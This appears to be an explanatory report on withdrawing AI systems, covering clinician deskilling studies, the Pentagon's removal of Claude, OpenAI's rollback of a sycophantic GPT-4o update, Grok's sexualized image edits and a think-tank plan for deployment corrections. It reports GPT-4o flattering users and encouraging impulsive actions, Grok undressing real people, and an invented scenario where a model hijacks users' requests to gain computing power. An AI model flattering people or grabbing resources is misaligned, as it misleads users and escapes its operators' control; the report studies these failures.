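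*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

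Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, did not change. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the markings became less attentive without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

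The comparison was not randomized, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program at the same time, on January 1, 2022. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture, especially since the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI. But adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop in the detection rate, and the second group had more men, which should have raised it.

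With AI switched on, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, which adds to the doubt. Perhaps the software made up for only part of the doctors' lost attention. But both lower figures would also make sense if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI, and it treats the Polish result as an early signal.

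A Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal because it took the software away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

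| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the odds had fallen to 0.69 times their earlier level. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for these doctors, though a smaller loss remains possible.

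But the experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors did gain from it, but their third phase came on average about two years after they joined the trial. Ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some lost skill, and three of the seven performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can be reconciled, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the loss of attention may disappear once the software is gone for good. If so, a hospital that withdraws such a tool should expect its worst results early on and could arrange extra checks for that period.

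### An accounting firm that had forgotten how

The endoscopists never stopped looking for polyps themselves. People are more likely to lose an ability when software does the whole task. Frimpong, who counts lost skill as a kind of AI debris, cites research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that lose value over time. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they no longer understood the work well enough to do it unaided. The firm recovered as they relearned the steps the software had performed.

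In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the same researchers explain how such a loss can build up unnoticed. As accountants came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge, and checked its results less carefully. Managers became complacent too. The accounts still came out on time, so neither group saw a problem. As the staff's skills weakened, they needed the software more.

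This was one firm using conventional accounting software, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills beforehand, so the case can't show how common or severe such losses are. It does show that asking staff whether they could manage without a system is a poor check, because they may sincerely but mistakenly believe they could. A manager would learn more by having them work without it for a day.

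Recovery also depends on which staff remain. Frimpong argues that organizations tend to assume human skill will return once a system is gone, although experienced staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgment. An organization can relearn a task quickly if a few people still remember it, but a firm that has hired only staff trained on the software would have to bring in outside help.

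### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military faced larger technical obstacles with Claude. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Staff used it to search large datasets, write software and build automated workflows. It also became part of Maven, a Palantir system that analyzes intelligence and helps select targets.

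Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon said that any software it buys must be available for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the government ordered the military to stop using Claude within six months. On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred Pentagon contractors from using the company's products in their defense work after the phase-out.

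The order did not follow a finding that Claude had harmed anyone or worked badly, which limits the comparison with medicine. A doctor who continued a practice after a trial had contradicted it was disregarding evidence about patients, whereas Pentagon staff were being told to give up a tool they thought was the best available. Their resistance doesn't show that they would have defended a system they knew to be dangerous.

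Reuters interviewed staff, former officials and contractors that March, in a report republished by Air Force Times. One contractor said the Pentagon's career technology staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful. People had gone back to using Microsoft Excel for some tasks that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. This return to spreadsheets shows a loss of output. Complaints alone are weak evidence of dependence, since users have also protested when developers retired chatbots that had newer successors.

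Maven contained prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace the model. Developers faced losing the agents they had created to sift through data. Any replacement also needed certification for military networks. One contractor thought recertification could take months, and Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

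Some people deliberately delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

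*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the migration was done and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", but on October 5 the BBC reported that Claude was still being used inside Maven. The two accounts may concern different parts of a large system, and outsiders can't check because the network is classified. In October the Pentagon said that its use of Claude had ended, more than a month after the deadline.

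Missing the deadline by about a month is a fairly good result for a task that one contractor had expected to take over a year. Michael's 90% figure needs some caution because he did not explain what it was a share of, and the remaining 10% may have included the systems that were hardest to change. Still, the predictions made in March were probably too pessimistic, because Saunders was describing the normal process and the Pentagon hurried this one. Estimates of how long a removal will take naturally come from the people who know the system best, who are often also the people who least want it removed.

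Accounts differ on whether the military is worse off. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok, from xAI, far faster than both. But he was responsible for the change and had good reason to call it a success. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government's own AI platform, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, so the difference in time isn't a fair comparison of the models.

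Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because that model could have fallen behind its competitors. His point holds regardless of who was right in the dispute. The military now uses several companies' models on its networks.

The courts left the outcome uncertain for months. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case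 in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A reversal therefore remained a real possibility until the migration was nearly complete, which gave anyone who had delayed in the hope of one a reason for waiting.

### Five kinds of switching cost

In the decision model, the cost of stopping was a single number, but these cases suggest it has at least five parts. They last for different lengths of time, and an organization would reduce each in a different way.

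| Cost | Where it appeared | How long it lasted | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical replacement | Palantir's workflows in Maven | Months | Building workflows that run on more than one model |
| Retraining | Military staff moving to other models | Unclear | Giving staff some practice with a second model |
| Certification | Classified military networks | Months | Certifying a fallback in advance |
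| Lost skill | The accounting firm; perhaps the Polish clinics | Until staff relearned the work | Regular work without the system |
| Hope of reversal | Pentagon staff, a federal agency and contractors | Until the dispute seemed settled | A firm deadline and stated conditions for return |

The Italian programmers faced almost none of these obstacles. They used ChatGPT through a website, had built little around it and needed nobody's permission to try something else. Two or three years later, the military had connected Claude to other software and given it access to classified data. The difference is consistent with the survey in which technology managers were reluctant to replace closely connected systems.

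Replacing a model and certifying its replacement are the easiest costs to plan for, because an organization can pay most of them in advance. It could build and certify a fallback while the first model is still running, then switch to it within days. The fallback costs money every year and may never be needed, so it makes most sense for systems whose sudden loss would endanger people.

Unlike the other obstacles to removal, hope of reversal comes from the order itself. An agency that expects a settlement saves money by waiting, much as the organization in the decision model gains by waiting for a test result. If many agencies wait, the system stays in use past the deadline, and its supporters can argue that removing it is impractical. A regulator withdrawing a harmful system could weaken this incentive by stating what evidence it would need to allow the system back and by enforcing intermediate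 deadlines. A finding of harm might also give agencies less hope than a contract dispute did, since the two sides could not settle it by agreeing on new terms.

Lost skill matters most when no substitute exists. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so most of its staff had to learn a different AI model rather than work without one. If a model were withdrawn because of a fault that all the leading models shared, switching suppliers would not help. Staff would have to do the work themselves, as some did with Excel in March, and an organization like the accounting firm might find out only then that nobody remembered how.

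## How AI developers have rolled back their own models

A developer can replace a model that it hosts much faster than the Pentagon could remove another company's model, which took more than seven months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a faulty update to one of its models in April 2025, five days after it began releasing the update. But when it removed the whole model that August, users protested, and the final removal took another six months.

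### The flattering update

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its default model was GPT‑4o, which OpenAI updated every few months to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

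The fault came from training. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

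Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality makes up 90% of the reward and popularity 10%, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 7.7 to 6.3. If quality makes up 60% and popularity 40%, the flattering answer earns the higher reward, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

Before the release, the model did well when OpenAI tested it on standard sets of questions. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

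The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves. Some said the update felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, so OpenAI had to weigh a vague objection against good scores. It relied on the scores and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had used approval as a surrogate outcome for usefulness. It was a bad surrogate here because many people like flattery, so the model's flattery could raise its score. A larger A/B test that also measured approval might only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

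| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored feedback and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended; late that night, changed the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to reduce the problem |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
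| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished restoring it |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a detailed explanation |

The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI rolled back the new version after two days of feedback and internal signals, without waiting for anyone to measure harm. It could act on so little evidence because reverting was easy. The previous version had been running until that week, and users had not had time to build anything around the new one. Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI alone, and the company did not say how many people complained or which signal was decisive.

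Afterward, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give expert testers more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and describe known limitations when it announced an update. These promises all concern what happens at or before launch, and none specifies what would make OpenAI withdraw a model already in use.

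### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the older model, which was known for its people-pleasing style even without the April update. They protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company says it used this feedback to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to give users more control over a model's tone.

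On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates its use among paying subscribers, the only people who could still choose it. If 0.1% refers to all ChatGPT users and one in twenty of them paid for a subscription, about 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

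Some users responded by building their own versions of GPT-4o, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* a few days before the retirement. The article quotes a psychologist who says "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go. This is one expert's interpretation, and reports about the most upset users don't show how common such attachment was.

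The retirement was also only partial. OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Organizations that used ChatGPT for work could keep certain older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI retired a newer model, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

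### Why the update was easier to remove than the model

Unlike the April rollback, which was a reversal, the August removal of GPT-4o was a replacement. In medicine, replacement is usually easier than reversal because the new treatment is better. OpenAI thought GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, but the protesters thought the company was replacing a good product with a worse one.

Users also had much longer to adapt to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months by August. In that time people had learned how to get what they wanted from it, and some had come to treat it as a companion.

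OpenAI's stated reasons differed as well. In April it told users that the model had a fault. In January 2026 it cited low usage and improvements in newer models as reasons for the retirement, and did not mention harm. We can't tell whether evidence of harm would have persuaded the protesters. Some breast cancer patients still defended Avastin after the trial results became unfavorable, because they believed it was helping them.

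OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back as easily as it had removed it. This makes a mistaken withdrawal of a hosted model easy to correct, but also gives users a reason to protest against a justified one. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, the model's supporters knew that protest could work. OpenAI handled its second attempt to withdraw the model differently. It first changed the newer models in response to complaints, then announced the withdrawal date about two weeks ahead.

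### Google Earth and Grok

Two cases from 2026 suggest that companies do not always withdraw an AI tool quickly just because it is new. Google removed one recently added image tool within a day, while X restricted another in stages and left much of it working.

On July 30, 2026, Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and generate an image from the real satellite, aerial and 3D data. The next day, reporters from the news agency AFP used it to fabricate images of an explosion in Paris and a bomb crater in Russia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Researchers who verify pictures from wars were furious because they rely on Google Earth to expose fakes.

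Google first replied to critics that the images carried invisible watermarks and that its policies prohibited misinformation. The critics were not satisfied, and a watermark helps only if someone checks for it. On July 31, Google removed the button, less than a day after users got it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*). Google said that professionals had found good uses for the tool but other people had shared images that appeared to break its rules. It planned to work on stronger safeguards during the pause.

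Nobody had shown that a picture from the tool had caused serious harm. But few people could have come to rely on it in a day, and Google had more to lose by keeping it than by removing it, because Google Earth's value depends on people trusting what it shows.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post someone's photo and ask Grok to undress the person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 sexualized images of children, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

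Michigan Public (2026) reports that the researcher Kolina Koltai had already noticed Grok responding to such requests in May 2025, and that xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for its separate Grok app that summer. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in early January 2026, after the images had spread widely, a post from the Grok account admitted "lapses in safeguards".

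Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X's first restriction only stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies (TechSpot, 2026). People could still edit images on X's desktop site, in the X app by pressing on a picture, or in the separate Grok app.

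On January 14, X announced broader limits. According to DW, the company said the Grok account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that X would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop could easily be chance in samples this small. Grok's public account was posting far fewer of these images, so the limits had some effect, but mainly where the public could see the results.

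ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so xAI can't blame a lack of technology. The company probably saw permissiveness as an attraction. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed the safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

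Regulators have been slower than X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on October 14, nine months after it began, with no finding on whether X broke the law. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and had not decided it by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. X announced its main limits nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, so public pressure and the threat of penalties appear to have worked faster than any ruling. Press coverage, two national blocks and action by several regulators all came within the same few days, so their effects can't be separated.

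### A plan for withdrawing models

All these companies had to decide what to do after a problem became public. In September 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published one of the first detailed plans for making such decisions in advance. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue that tests before release will miss some dangers and others will appear later, when people find ways to make a model more capable. Their plan adapts methods that security teams use to respond to computer attacks. It covers catastrophic risks from hosted models, but its tools also suit smaller problems.

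| Type of measure | Examples from the plan | Similar step in a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or keep only approved ones | X limited some image editing to paying subscribers |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | None described here |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Filter dangerous answers, or limit how long a model can act alone | Google removed the image button; X limited edits of real people |
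| Restrict uses | Ban the model from high-stakes applications | None described here |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from the market, cut the power, or destroy it | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

O'Brien and colleagues treat restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, mainly as a fallback for users who lose the current model. This list does not include it as a separate type of measure.

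The plan has four stages. During preparation, a developer lists the ways its model could cause a disaster, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. During monitoring, staff collect data from repeated tests, user reports and the news, and separate real problems from false alarms. During execution, the developer alerts authorities, contains the damage and tries to fix the cause. During recovery, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outside experts, before restoring it, and then studies why it missed the problem.

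In O'Brien and colleagues' biological weapons example, the threshold is "demonstrable evidence" that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the current model running only for approved users who need it for safety, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it fixed the problem.

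They also discuss who should have the power to stop a model. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop it. In one invented scenario, a model begins hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The night team's leader shuts the model down without waking them, because the company's instructions allow this.

The same scenario shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. The developer automatically restricts access when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the faulty responses, because other software receives the rest. If the 3% refers to all responses, the restriction starts only once about 30% of them are faulty, even if people report every faulty response they see. A lower threshold would catch the problem earlier but cause more false alarms. O'Brien and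 colleagues therefore suggest low thresholds for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and high ones for a shutdown.

By this standard, OpenAI was partly prepared in April 2025. It had the previous version ready and could change the system prompt within hours, but had no test or threshold for sycophancy. X had no effective safeguard and, apparently, little willingness to use one. Vergnolle found that the three annual risk reports X had submitted under EU law did not mention Grok.

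O'Brien and colleagues recognize that a plan can fail because the developer doesn't want to follow it. A company that shuts down a model may break its customers' software and lose them to a less careful competitor. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Other companies hadn't had time to build much on either model. O'Brien and colleagues predict that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depend on them, which fits the difference between OpenAI's two attempts.

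### What developers have committed to

Developers' safety frameworks contain some of this planning, but most of their requirements apply before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development as well.

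Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more explicit about models already in use. Under the October 2024 version, if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

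OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are not acceptable or are likely to become unacceptable soon. How strict this promise is depends on the company, because each one defines acceptable risk for itself.

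These documents mainly cover severe dangers, such as weapons and large cyberattacks. The flattering update and the Google Earth button probably would not have met their conditions for withdrawal, but both companies acted anyway. Public embarrassment seems to have prompted action over less serious faults than the formal thresholds would have. But it works only for faults that outsiders can see, so formal thresholds matter more when a developer discovers a hidden danger in its own tests.

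Retirement policies protect users in a different way, by giving them time to move to another model. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the parameters of such models for as long as the company exists. Notice is useful when a developer is replacing a sound model, but keeping a model running through the notice period is dangerous if it is causing harm. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts let the developer restrict a model in an emergency without breaking its promises about notice or reliable service. Otherwise, the developer could restore a dangerous model too soon to avoid paying damages.

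### Why a rollback can fail

Software that depends on a model may stop working when the model changes. Programmers write instructions to suit one model's behavior, and other programs may require its answers in an exact format. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If a model completes each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole task about 82% of the time. If its replacement is correct 97% of the time per step, that figure falls to about 54%. A replacement with a similar benchmark score could therefore fail at work the old model did well.

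Information saved while the faulty model was running also remains after a rollback. ChatGPT can store notes about a user for later conversations, and OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. If ChatGPT noted a user's bad idea as a sound plan during those days in April, restoring the old model would not have corrected the note. The same applies to files, medical notes or computer code that a model has written. To undo the effects, an organization would need to know which version produced each item.

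Many search tools have a related problem. They use a model to convert each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings have similar lists. Lists from different models can't be compared, so replacing the model means converting the whole archive again. At 100 documents a second, converting 10 million would take about 28 hours. An organization can do this in advance for a fallback model, but it then has to keep two sets of lists up to date.

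Fine-tuned models are harder to roll back. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example on a company's own documents. If θ stands for the original model's parameters and Δ for the changes the extra training made, the result is:

fine-tuned model = θ + Δ

A model fine-tuned from a withdrawn model is still built on the original's weights, so it may keep the same fault. The customer can't simply add the changes from fine-tuning to an older model, because those changes were trained to work with the withdrawn model's weights. The customer would usually have to fine-tune the older model and test the result again. A developer that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can at least find them and switch them off.

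The older model may share the fault. In the scenario about the model that hijacks requests, the developer does not restore any earlier version until it has checked whether those versions could do the same. If all of them could, the only fallbacks would be another company's model, ordinary software or human workers.

Even the developer of a hosted model may not control every copy, because it may have given the parameters to a partner or run the model on a cloud provider's servers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has full access and where the model runs, so that they can reach all these parties in an emergency.

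No such record exists for a popular open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded these models from their plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version and asks websites to remove the old one, people can rename their copies, compress them, or combine them with other models, which makes the copies harder to recognize. In an early example, Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days, but the model's parameters remained available to download.

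On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to promote American alternatives, so a long estimate helps their case for acting now.

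Their warning is plausible for the economy as a whole, because nobody knows where all the copies and fine-tuned versions are. It is less convincing for a single company that knows where it uses a model. The Pentagon removed Claude sooner than some predicted, and most companies don't need to certify a new model for classified networks.

The lack of central control also makes open-weight models attractive. A company that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will retire it with two weeks' notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If developers withdraw hosted models often or without good reasons, customers have more reason to choose models that nobody can withdraw.
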